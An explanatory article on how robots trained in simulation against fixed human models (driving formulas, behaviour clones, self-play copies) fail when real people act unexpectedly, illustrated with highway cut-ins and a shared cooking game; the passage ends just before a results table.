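# Robots trained against a fixed model of people: how they fail when a person acts unexpectedly, in driving and shared cooking

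## How robots are trained with models of people

Many robots that will work near people learn their behaviour in simulation, where a computer program called the human model takes the place of the person. Practice with real people would be slow, and on a road it would be dangerous. The human model can be a short formula for how drivers brake or a neural network fitted to recordings of people. It is always simpler than a person, so the robot will eventually meet someone who does something the model rarely or never did.

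On a highway, a person might act unexpectedly by changing lanes. An automated car is driving at 80 km/h, and a car slightly ahead in the next lane is moving at the same speed. Without warning, the other car moves into the automated car's lane, leaving a 10-metre gap. At 80 km/h, the automated car covers 10 metres in less than half a second.

The surprise can be much milder in a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot and a person cooking onion soup together. One soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The layout makes the person quicker with onions and the robot quicker at serving, so the efficient plan is for her to turn round and fetch an onion. But she is standing next to the plates and reaches for one. A robot that expects her to follow the efficient plan keeps walking towards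 its own plates, and neither of them adds the missing onion.

### The training problem

Both robots can learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The simulation runs in short time steps. The state is everything that matters about the scene at one step, such as the cars' positions and speeds, or who is holding which onion. At each step, the robot picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the robot receives a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to good and bad events. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An episode is one run from start to finish.

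Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in steps of 0.1 seconds and episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. The policy observes the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road within 100 metres, then sets a steering angle and an acceleration of at most 4 m/s² in either direction. It earns 0.25 for each waypoint and loses points for a collision, with a larger penalty at higher speed. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a simpler reward, consisting only of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

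The learning algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher total reward. It maximises the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cornelisse and colleagues ran 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The training distribution consists of the situations and partner behaviours that occur during training and how often each occurs.

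### From two agents to one

The next state depends on both the robot's action and the person's. $T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the robot does $a_R$ and the human does $a_H$. As it stands, the robot's problem has no definite solution. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that the robot's best policy depends heavily on the human's policy, which the robot does not control.

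The designer gets round this by fixing a human model $\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each human action in each state. The human's action then averages out:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$$

The left-hand side is a sum over everything the human might do, where each term is the probability that the model does it times the probability that $s'$ follows. The reward is averaged in the same way. The left-hand side has no term for the person, who is now part of the environment, like the friction of the road, so any standard single-agent method can be used. If the method works well, it finds something close to the best response, which is the policy that earns the highest expected reward with that one partner.

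The probabilities in the human model affect which action the robot learns to take. Suppose, using invented numbers, that walking to the plates is worth 20 points if the person fetches the onion and nothing if she does not, while fetching the onion itself is worth 12 points to the robot whatever she does. If the model says she fetches the onion 95% of the time, walking to the plates is worth 19 points on average, so it is the best response. Fetching the onion becomes the better choice only if that probability falls below 60%. If the model gives one of her actions zero probability, the outcomes of that action don't count toward the average, and the robot never encounters in training the states that only that action leads to.

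Carroll and colleagues put a learned human model inside their kitchen environment and trained the robot as if it were alone. Driving simulators have the same setup built in. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) provides an interface in which the engineer controls one car, and human models or recordings move everything else.

The formula applies to a human model whose actions depend only on the current state. People also act on what happened a minute ago and on habits that nobody can see. Knott and colleagues handle this by treating the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state, which the robot can learn about only from the partner's actions. This is still a single-agent problem, but it is harder, and a policy without memory cannot solve it properly.

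### Human models in common use

The noisily rational chooser comes from economics and cognitive science. The designer supplies a value $Q_H(s, a_H)$, the total reward that the person can still expect if she takes action $a_H$ now and continues well afterwards. The Boltzmann formula turns values into probabilities:

$$P(a_H \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(s, a_H)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q_H(s, a)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the modelled person favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, her chance of picking the best action approaches 100%. With two actions worth 1 and 0, she takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$. This parameter is traditionally called the rationality coefficient. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018)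 instead calls it model confidence, since a low value may only mean that the designer has misjudged what the person wants. In the paper's example, a drone's model predicts that a woman will walk straight to a known goal, but she steps around a coffee spill.

This model requires the designer to know what the person wants. It also assumes that the best action is the most likely one, whatever the value of $\beta$, which is not always true of people. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which 30 drivers had to choose between stopping at a yellow light and accelerating. Even when the light turned red in only 5% of trials and accelerating was the better choice, they preferred to stop. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticize the standard model for treating each choice as independent of earlier ones, given the current state. If a commuter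 takes the longer route four days in a row, the model still predicts the shorter route on day five. Fisac and colleagues also assumed that the person does not react to the robot, which they thought reasonable for a small drone.

Highway simulations mostly use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration:

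$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's own speed, $v_0$ its driver's preferred speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ and a term for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ is usually 4. The car approaches $v_0$ on a clear road and brakes when the gap is too small, because the term with $s^*/s$ then dominates.

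Treiber and colleagues restricted the model to a single lane and deliberately made it accident-free. It has no reaction time and no term for anything except the car ahead. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, worked through the lane change described above, with both cars at 80 km/h and 10 metres apart. With their parameters, the desired gap is about 35 metres and the formula gives a deceleration of roughly 16 m/s². The simulated car therefore brakes at 8 m/s², which they took to be the physical limit. Kesting and colleagues consider the situation only mildly critical, because the gap is not closing, and their revised model never brakes harder than 2 m/s² in it. So when a robot cuts in on IDM traffic, the simulated drivers brake for it instantly and very hard.

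An IDM car also never changes lanes on its own. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*), IDM cars follow the centre of their lane. In Waymax, each IDM car follows the path that the real car took and adjusts only its speed, so it changes lanes only where the real car did.

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements instead of following a formula, so their lane changes are real. This method assumes that everybody would have moved the same way whatever the robot did, which is nearly true while the robot drives as the recorded car did. If the robot brakes earlier, the car behind runs into it, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. Designers often mix the two methods. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists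 even when the cars react to the robot, on the grounds that pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and hard to model.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict a person's next action from recordings of people, by raising the probability it assigns to the actions they took. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, split them into two groups, and fitted a small network to each. The clones sometimes got stuck, such as by repeatedly walking into each other, so they added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. A designer who trains a robot with a clone assumes that future partners and situations will resemble the recorded ones. In this study, the recorded people had played with other people and never with the robot. Unlike real players, the clones also do not learn during a game.

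Self-play needs no recordings because copies of the policy act as the other agents. The copies improve as the policy does, so the human model keeps changing until training ends. This assumes that a person would do what the robot would do in her place. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may well learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Sisask and colleagues try to make the copies more varied by giving each its own reward weights, so that some put avoiding collisions above everything else while others largely ignore them. Recent projects combine several human models. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving policy among log-replay and IDM cars, and a variant in which copies of the policy also drive up to ten other cars performed about as well on average.

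### Two places to train and test

Waymax is a driving simulator that starts from recorded traffic. Its default data set holds more than 100,000 snippets of 9 seconds each. Waymax uses the first second to place the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then simulates the remaining 8 seconds in 80 steps. It counts a collision when the outlines of two road users overlap as seen from above. The recordings come from dense city driving, so a designer concerned with highway lane changes should first count how many the data contain.

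The kitchen is Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game, which Carroll and colleagues wrote for research on cooperation. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points, which both players share. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. There are five standard layouts:

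- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages each player is better placed for a different job, as in the scene with the plate and the onion.
- Coordination Ring is a loop that the players have to travel without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination neither player can finish a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards players who pass onions across a counter and do not carry them round.

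### Three kinds of test

A robot's score depends on which partner it is tested with. The easiest test uses the partner from training, which is the same human model or, in self-play, another copy of the policy. This test shows whether learning worked, and Cornelisse and colleagues use their self-play test partly to check this.

A harder test uses a held-out model, one not used to train the policy. Carroll and colleagues trained their robot with the clone from one group of games and tested it with the clone from the other group, which they call the proxy. The two clones share a network design, a list of input features, a kitchen and a pool of players, so they are likely to make errors in similar situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real human. In driving, IDM traffic and log replay serve as held-out partners for a policy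 trained by self-play. Log replay counts as a model even though its movements are human, because the people in the recording cannot respond to the robot.

To test robots with real people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of robot. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a newer study with 73 people on two layouts. Each participant played one 200-step episode with an agent from each of six training methods. The software picked each agent at random from eight trained separately with that method, so that one lucky training run could not decide the result. Participants then rated, among other things, how often the agent got in their way.

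Tests with real people should count for most, because only people adapt, hesitate and improvise as people do. But such tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. Something that one person in a thousand does has about a 7% chance of appearing among 73 participants. Knott and colleagues tried testing with people first and found that differences between players obscured the signal unless the sample was very large.

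### What to write down before training

Each human model carries assumptions that are easy to forget once the reward curve starts to rise. A designer should have at least these on paper:

- What the modelled person wants, and how anyone knows.
- What she reacts to: the robot, only the car ahead, or nothing.
- Whether her next action depends on the current state alone or also on what happened earlier.
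- Whether she gets used to the robot over time.
- Which plausible actions the model never takes, or almost never, such as a lane change without warning or a reach for the wrong plate.
- Who the recorded people were, where they were, and whom they were driving or cooking with.
- What the test partner has in common with the training partner: data, formula or code.

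## Why a policy that does well with its human model can fail with a person

A robot trained against a human model learns replies to the things the model does. A person will sometimes do something else, and then the robot's reply may be wrong, or it may never have learned one. There are five common causes:

- Training never reached the situation.
- The modelled people always gave way.
- The robot learned private conventions with copies of itself.
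- The robot was too sure about what the person wanted.
- The person changed her behaviour because of the robot.

These overlap, and a single failure in a kitchen can involve three of them. This section discusses them in turn, after describing the consequences of a wrong prediction.

### The onion and the plate

In the kitchen scene from Carroll and colleagues, the robot walks to its plates because its model predicts that its partner will fetch the onion. With the invented payoffs from the previous section, that choice earns 20 points if she does and nothing if she doesn't. The model puts the chance that she does at 95%, so the predicted average is 19 points. Suppose that real people standing next to the plates fetch the onion only 40% of the time. Walking to the plates then earns 8 points on average, which is 11 fewer than predicted and 4 fewer than the 12 the robot could have had by fetching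 the onion itself. During training, the average score stays at 19 because the model still fetches the onion 95% of the time.

The trouble continues after the first wrong move. Both players now hold a plate, but there is only one soup to serve, and the other pot still needs an onion. The robot has to put its plate down on a counter before it can pick up an onion. Knott and colleagues included this position in a set of hand-written tests. If the robot holds the same object as its partner and she is closer to using it, the robot should put its own down. A robot whose training partner nearly always went for the onion has rarely encountered this position. Cooking cannot start until the third onion is in, so the soup is delayed for as long as the robot hesitates.

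This can happen even when the partner does nothing odd. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both players and revised it after every move. It did worse with their human model than with a copy of itself, and much of the drop seemed to come from the partner moving more slowly than the plan assumed.

Training against copies worked well in Go, even though human opponents also make moves that the program didn't predict. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why. In each, the program chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right. The first game is competitive. The program goes right for a predicted 3 points, because a good opponent would then go left. The opponent goes right by mistake, and the program gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The program goes left, based on the prediction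 that the human will pick the branch worth 8. She picks the other one, and they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The difference lies in what the program assumes about the human's move. With $r$ as the program's reward, its expected values in the two games are

$$V_{\text{competitive}} = \max_{a_R}\min_{a_H} r(a_R, a_H), \qquad V_{\text{shared}} = \max_{a_R}\max_{a_H} r(a_R, a_H).$$

In the competitive game, the program plans for the human move that is worst for it, so any other move leaves it at least as well off. In the shared game, it plans for the best human move, so any other move cannot help and may hurt. Highway driving has some of both, since drivers compete for space but a collision is bad for everyone. A driver's mistake can therefore hurt the robot, whereas an opponent's mistake in Go would help the program.

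### How small errors add up

A human model that is slightly wrong about every choice can, over a long episode, reduce the robot's performance as much as one that is badly wrong about a single choice, like the model in the kitchen example.

The usual measure of disagreement is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the person has a 95% chance of fetching the onion under the model but actually fetches it 40% of the time, the total variation is 0.55. Suppose the total variation between the model and the person is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, an episode lasts $T$ steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. How much can the robot's expected return with the person differ from its expected return with the model?

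Imagine two runs side by side, with the same robot and the same starting state, one with the model and one with the person. As long as the runs have been identical, both partners face the same state, and we can match up the random draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The robot and the rest of the simulator can use the same random numbers in both runs. The chance that the runs are still identical after $t$ human actions is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which gives

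$$P(\text{the runs have parted by step } t) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^t \le t\varepsilon.$$

While the runs are identical, the rewards are too. Once they have parted, the rewards at any one step can differ by at most $R_{\max}$. The expected difference at step $t$ is then at most $t\varepsilon R_{\max}$, and adding up the steps gives

$$\left|J_{\text{person}} - J_{\text{model}}\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon R_{\max} = \varepsilon R_{\max}\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

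where $J$ is the expected total reward. For the single choice in the kitchen, $T = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.55$ and $R_{\max} = 20$, so the bound is 11 points, exactly the shortfall above.

With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 \times 1275\,R_{\max} = 12.75\,R_{\max}$, out of a possible $50\,R_{\max}$. A model that is wrong by one percentage point can therefore overstate the robot's score by up to about a quarter of the maximum. The bound grows roughly with the square of the episode length, and at 100 steps it is $50.5\,R_{\max}$ out of a possible $100\,R_{\max}$.

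This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the linear version overcounts because it lets the probability of an error exceed 1 at long horizons. Replacing $t\varepsilon$ with $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ corrects this and lowers the 50-step figure to $10.9\,R_{\max}$. They also show that the corrected bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Their worst case has two states. The agent earns the full reward in the first until a small error moves it to the second, where it earns nothing from then on.

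In that worst case, the robot never recovers from its first surprise. A crash is close to this. If the robot instead loses at most five steps of reward per surprise and then continues as if nothing had happened, its expected loss over 50 steps is at most $0.01 \times 50 \times 5 = 2.5\,R_{\max}$. A kitchen robot can recover this way if it can put down a useless plate and carry on. How well a robot recovers may matter more than further accuracy in the human model.

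The bound compares how one policy does with the model and with the person. A designer may also want to know how much better some other policy would have done with the person. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal for the model loses at most twice the bound compared with the best policy for the real environment. In the 50-step example, that limit is 25.5 out of 50 on the simple version and about 21.8 on the tight one. The real loss can be much smaller, but a designer who wants a guarantee from the accuracy of the human model alone will rarely get a useful one. An Overcooked test game in Carroll and colleagues' experiments lasts 400 steps, and the tight bound itself at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 303 out of 400.

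### Why accuracy on recordings does not measure the error

Testing how well the model predicts held-out recordings of people does not work as a way to estimate $\varepsilon$, for two reasons.

Accuracy and total variation are different quantities. Suppose drivers in a given traffic situation change lanes 1% of the time and a model predicts that they never do. The model is right 99% of the time, but the lane changes it misses may be the only cases that matter.

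The larger problem is that the recordings come from the wrong states. The derivation needs $\varepsilon$ to hold wherever the two runs go, and the robot's actions determine much of where they go. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit in a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the states and actions the policy reaches in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version with two terms, one for the bias of the learned model and one for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. For a human model fitted to people cooking with people, the second term is the difference between the robot and a human cook, which held-back recordings do not measure.

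An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the total variation distance between the model and real drivers is 0.005 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 when two cars are very close together, which happens in 0.1% of the recorded steps. The model's average error over the recordings is then about 0.0055. If a robot that has learned to squeeze into small gaps spends 20% of its time very close to another car, the model's average error over the robot's states is about 0.10, some 19 times larger.

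Reinforcement learning makes such a shift likely because it reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. If a cloned driver with no data on 5-metre gaps happens to make room whenever the robot pushes in, pushing in raises the score, and the robot does it more often. Carroll and colleagues warn that imitation-learned human models go wrong away from their data and that reinforcement learning will exploit these errors. Their clone predicted real people much less well when those people were playing with a robot, although it still did better than assuming that people play like the robot. To estimate $\varepsilon$ properly, a designer would have to put people in the states that the trained robot reaches and record what they do, then repeat this after each round of training because the states would change.

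### Situations that training never reached

A neural network produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. In states that the robot visited often during training, the reward has shaped that action. In other states, the action is a by-product of what the network learned elsewhere, so it may or may not be sensible.

States that are rare in training cause nearly as much trouble as states that are missing from it. Suppose the reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision, and a sudden cut-in happens in one training episode out of 10,000. A policy that crashes in every cut-in loses 2 points each time compared with arriving, which is only 0.0002 points per episode on average. Any change that gains an average of 0.001 points in ordinary traffic will therefore look like an improvement, even if it makes the policy crash in every cut-in.

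How often harsh cut-ins happen in simulated traffic depends on how the simulated drivers decide to change lanes. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) uses highway-env, a popular highway simulator whose cars follow a rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines the same rule with IDM. Under MOBIL, a car does not change lanes if that would force another vehicle to brake beyond a comfortable limit, and IDM estimates that braking. With the values in *DriveZero*, a minimum gap of 1 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, the desired gap at 30 m/s is at least 46 m. If another car moves in 8 m ahead, the braking term is $(46/8)^2$, or about 33 times the maximum acceleration. That is far above any comfortable limit, so a simulated driver following MOBIL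 never cuts in this closely, although people sometimes do.

*DriveZero* addresses a related gap, which is that emergency braking by the car ahead is rare in recorded driving. Its simulator marks each vehicle in front of the robot as a possible braker with a probability of 3%. A marked vehicle has a 5% chance of starting to brake at each 0.2-second step, and it then brakes at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. This works out to 92% of marked vehicles braking within ten seconds. The method adds hard braking to the training distribution, but not cars that appear from the next lane.

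Sisask and colleagues tested their driving policy in CARLA, a simulator they had not trained it in. The policy sometimes pulled out to pass the car ahead while another car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time but then stayed stopped, because neither could resolve the standoff. A car also sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish, and the team suspects that such turns were out of distribution. Together, these two kinds of blockage occurred in 17% of scenarios.

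In the kitchen, the missing states can be as mundane as plates left on the counters or a partner who has stopped to answer the door. Knott and colleagues tested both. The absent partner is the harder case because any single frame looks normal. A robot must remember the last few seconds to tell that she has stopped playing and that it should take over her jobs. They found that training from a wider range of starting states made robots more robust but somewhat lowered their average reward.

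### Drivers who always give way

A robot can learn the wrong response to a situation it has encountered many times in training if the modelled person always accommodates it. In the lane change example, suppose the robot is driving at 30 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². A car travelling at 25 m/s moves in 8 metres ahead of it and holds its speed.

Only the relative speed matters, and the robot is closing at 5 m/s. If it waits $d$ seconds before braking, it uses up $5d$ metres of the gap. Braking then takes another $5^2/(2 \times 4) = 3.1$ metres before the speeds match. The total is

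$$5d + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

With a delay of 0.5 s, the robot uses 5.6 of the 8 metres and avoids contact. With a delay of 1.5 s, it needs 10.6 metres, so it hits the other car about 1.6 seconds after the cut-in, at a relative speed of 4.6 m/s. The longest delay that avoids contact is just under one second. Better brakes would not prevent the collision at a delay of 1.5 s, because the robot would still need 9.1 metres when braking at 8 m/s².

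A delay of 1.5 s can come from what the robot learned as well as from a defect in its sensors or computer. Suppose every driver who cuts in during training speeds up at once to make room, some at 2 m/s² and some at 1 m/s². The table gives the smallest gap, in metres, for three ways of driving.

| Other driver after the cut-in | Robot never brakes | Brakes after 1.5 s | Brakes after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
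| Speeds up at 2 m/s² | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Speeds up at 1 m/s² | contact | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Holds speed | contact | contact | 2.4 |

If training contains only the drivers in the first two rows, a robot that never brakes will hit some of them, so it will learn to brake. But it has no reason to brake early, because waiting 1.5 s is always safe with these drivers and lets the robot see whether it has to brake at all. Early braking also lowers its score, since Sisask and colleagues subtract up to 0.01 points for every tenth of a second in which the car brakes or accelerates harder than 3 m/s². With the drivers who speed up at 1 m/s², the late robot brakes for 0.7 seconds and the early one for 0.9. With the others, the late robot doesn't need to brake, while the early one brakes for about 0.7 seconds. The best response to these drivers is therefore to wait. The resulting policy never crashes in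 simulation, but it hits a person who moves in and stays at 25 m/s.

The robot has the information it needs to tell the two drivers apart. Half a second after the cut-in, a driver speeding up at 1 m/s² is 0.5 m/s faster than one holding speed. But training never included a driver who held speed, so the robot was not trained to treat the two differently.

Real training sets are more mixed than this one, but they seem to show the same pattern. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) describe IDM traffic as predictable and cooperative, and argue that a policy trained in it learns to exploit the behavior that one formula produces. Policies trained by self-play similarly learn to rely on the behavior of policies like themselves. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures of their self-play policies among IDM cars. In 14% of them, a car in front or from the side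 braked and the policy hit it. In 11%, the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. They conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

Another of their measurements suggests how this happens. In their training, collision penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across drivers, so about 19% of pairs should include at least one driver with a penalty below 0.1. Such drivers were involved in 49% of collisions, and it made little difference how careful the other driver was. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much without the other's help. They may be right, but it is also possible that the careful drivers had learned to do only their share of what it takes to avoid a collision.

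The policy depends in a different way on the same simulator's pedestrians, who follow precomputed paths and never react. When a pedestrian walked over a crosswalk, the policy drove behind the pedestrian in 71% of cases and in front in 15%. Passing behind is fine as long as the pedestrian keeps walking, but the policy never encountered one in training who turned back.

### Private conventions

In self-play, the robot's partner runs the same policy as the robot, so it can always predict what the robot will do. This lets the two settle on conventions that work perfectly between them but that no one else shares.

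A simple example is two people meeting in a corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1 point. Otherwise, they bump into each other and earn nothing. A robot trained with copies of itself will learn to always keep left or always keep right, depending on chance events early in training. Either habit scores 100% with a copy of the robot, but 50% with a person who keeps left half the time.

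Carroll and colleagues saw this in their kitchens, though they present these observations as speculation. On the ring-shaped layout, a self-play robot usually expected traffic to move in one direction during any given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the robot kept colliding with them until they gave way. In the layout with two pots, the self-play robots used only the top one. A person would start filling the bottom pot while the robot stood waiting for her to deal with a soup in the top one. Carroll and colleagues also cite a stranger convention from programs trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. These programs used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

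On the road, the most important convention is who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenarios at junctions and roundabouts, with one car on the main road and another behind a stop line on a side road, timed to collide if neither slowed down. When two copies of the policy drove the cars, they never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy, and its behaviour changed in only one scenario, so it was deciding who went first by something other than the marking human drivers use.

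If a person is driving on the main road in one of those 37 or so scenarios, the robot will pull out of the side road expecting her to slow down, while she expects it to wait. The robot might still brake when she doesn't slow down, but the experiment did not test this. The perfect record between copies doesn't show whether it would, because the copy on the main road never failed to slow down.

More training does not obviously help, since the convention already earns the maximum reward in training. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps, and the policies still collided with IDM cars roughly ten times as often as with other self-play cars.

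### Too sure about what the person wants

Some robots try to infer a person's goal from her movements instead of relying on habits of this kind. They can go wrong by concluding more than the movements support.

Return to the kitchen, and suppose the robot considers two possible goals for its partner, the onion and a plate. It starts out 95% sure of the onion. It uses the Boltzmann model from the previous section, in which a step towards the person's goal is worth 1 and a step away from it 0. With $\beta = 5$, a person who wants the onion steps towards the plates only 0.7% of the time, and one who wants a plate does so 99.3% of the time. The partner now takes one step towards the plates. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that she wants a plate becomes

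$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.993}{0.05 \times 0.993 + 0.95 \times 0.007} \approx 0.89.$$

After a second step, the robot's belief that she wants a plate is 99.9%. This works well if she does want one, but she may have stepped aside to let the robot through and still be on her way to the onion. The robot has no hypothesis for stepping aside, so it treats the movement as strong evidence for the only other goal in its model. With $\beta = 1$, the same two steps would have raised its belief only to 28%. That robot is harder to mislead, but it is also slower to detect a real change of plan.

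*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives a driving example with higher stakes. An automated car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Her light is yellow, and if she accelerates she has a 95% chance of getting through before it turns red. Failure could mean a ticket or a collision, which in this example is bad enough to make stopping the rational choice. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational predicts that she will stop, so it turns across her lane even if she is a driver who likes risk and keeps coming.

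Changing $\beta$ does not fix this, since the noisily rational model never makes the worse option the likelier one. Kwon and colleagues use a model from behavioural economics instead, cumulative prospect theory, which distorts both the rewards and the probabilities before the choice. A probability $p$ receives the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

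If $\gamma$ is 0.6, a 5% risk gets a weight of about 13%. This can explain why some drivers stop when they should go, as most participants did in this paper's yellow-light survey, described earlier. With other settings, the model produces drivers who go when they should stop. In a second experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. The arm that predicted they would avoid risk, even when the risky choice was better, got in their way less than the arm that assumed noisy rationality. People also finished faster with it and preferred it.

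The typical participant in that survey was not someone who speeds through the yellow light, so a robot that expects typical behavior will usually be right. But it relies on that expectation at every junction, and a wrong prediction can cause a collision.

### People who change because of the robot

So far, the person's habits have been fixed, and the model has been wrong about them. But people also react to the robot, and over days or weeks they learn what it does. The person's action probabilities therefore depend on the robot's policy, and so does $\varepsilon$. A model that predicted people accurately before the robot arrived can be wrong about the same people a month later.

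*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car that merges by moving into a person's lane and relying on her to slow down. At first she does, but after several such merges she may accelerate to get past the car or to stop it from merging. However, if the car always yields, people may learn to drive aggressively around it.

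Suppose a robot car saves 5 seconds by merging if the driver yields and loses 10 if she blocks it. When 90% of drivers yield, trying to merge saves 3.5 seconds on average, so the robot always tries. Trying stops being worthwhile when fewer than two thirds yield. If the robot's own pushing has lowered the share to 60%, each attempt loses 1 second on average, but a policy trained with 90% keeps trying. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found that people do yield less over repeated interactions. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports a study in which people repeatedly met the same influencing car. Online participants chose between yielding and passing in three driving scenarios, and by the end they passed significantly more often than at the start. In a separate in-person test, thirty people also got further along their lane by the last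 interaction, so the robot was slowing them down less. Roundabouts were an exception, because people rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

People change in different directions, so a single correction to the human model cannot cover them all. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that earns a reward when its tower of coloured blocks matches the person's. When the robot keeps choosing green, a collaborative partner notices and chooses green too, a competitive one switches to orange, and a third ignores the robot and builds what she likes. The same person may also move from one of these attitudes to another.

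People's adaptation can also help the robot. In the smallest kitchen that Carroll and colleagues used, the self-play robots kept to one route to the serving hatch, even when somebody was standing in it. People learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why the self-play robots' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the human model, which cannot learn. A good score is therefore harder to interpret, since some of it may come from the person learning to walk around the robot. People have time to learn this in a kitchen, but a driver with a robot closing in from 8 metres behind has only about a second and a half.

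Most people will yield the first time they meet the merging car, so a user study in which each person meets it only once can't show whether they would keep yielding. Sagheb and colleagues ran more than 25 interactions per person, with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, and the difference between short-term and lasting influence appeared only over repeated interactions. Robots that assumed a fixed human response lost their influence as people adapted, while one that also modelled how its present actions would change people's future behaviour kept more of it.

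## Testing a driving policy against drivers it was not trained with

A designer can test how much a driving policy depends on its training partner by keeping the policy fixed and changing only the model that drives the other cars. The scenes, starting positions and definition of a collision stay the same. If the collision rate rises sharply, either the policy learned something that works only with its training partner, or the new drivers are harder for any policy to handle. Running a second policy, trained with a different partner, through the same tests helps to separate these explanations, since a harder test should raise the collision rate of both policies. The designer can record the results in a table with one row per training partner and one column per test partner.

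### Swapping the traffic in Waymax

Fu and colleagues published a small table of this kind in 2023. They used DQN, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The policy lost 1 point for every step in a collision and 1 for every step off the road, and earned nothing for making progress. They trained some policies among IDM cars and others among cars on log replay, then tested each policy in both kinds of traffic. The figures are percentages of episodes with a collision, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

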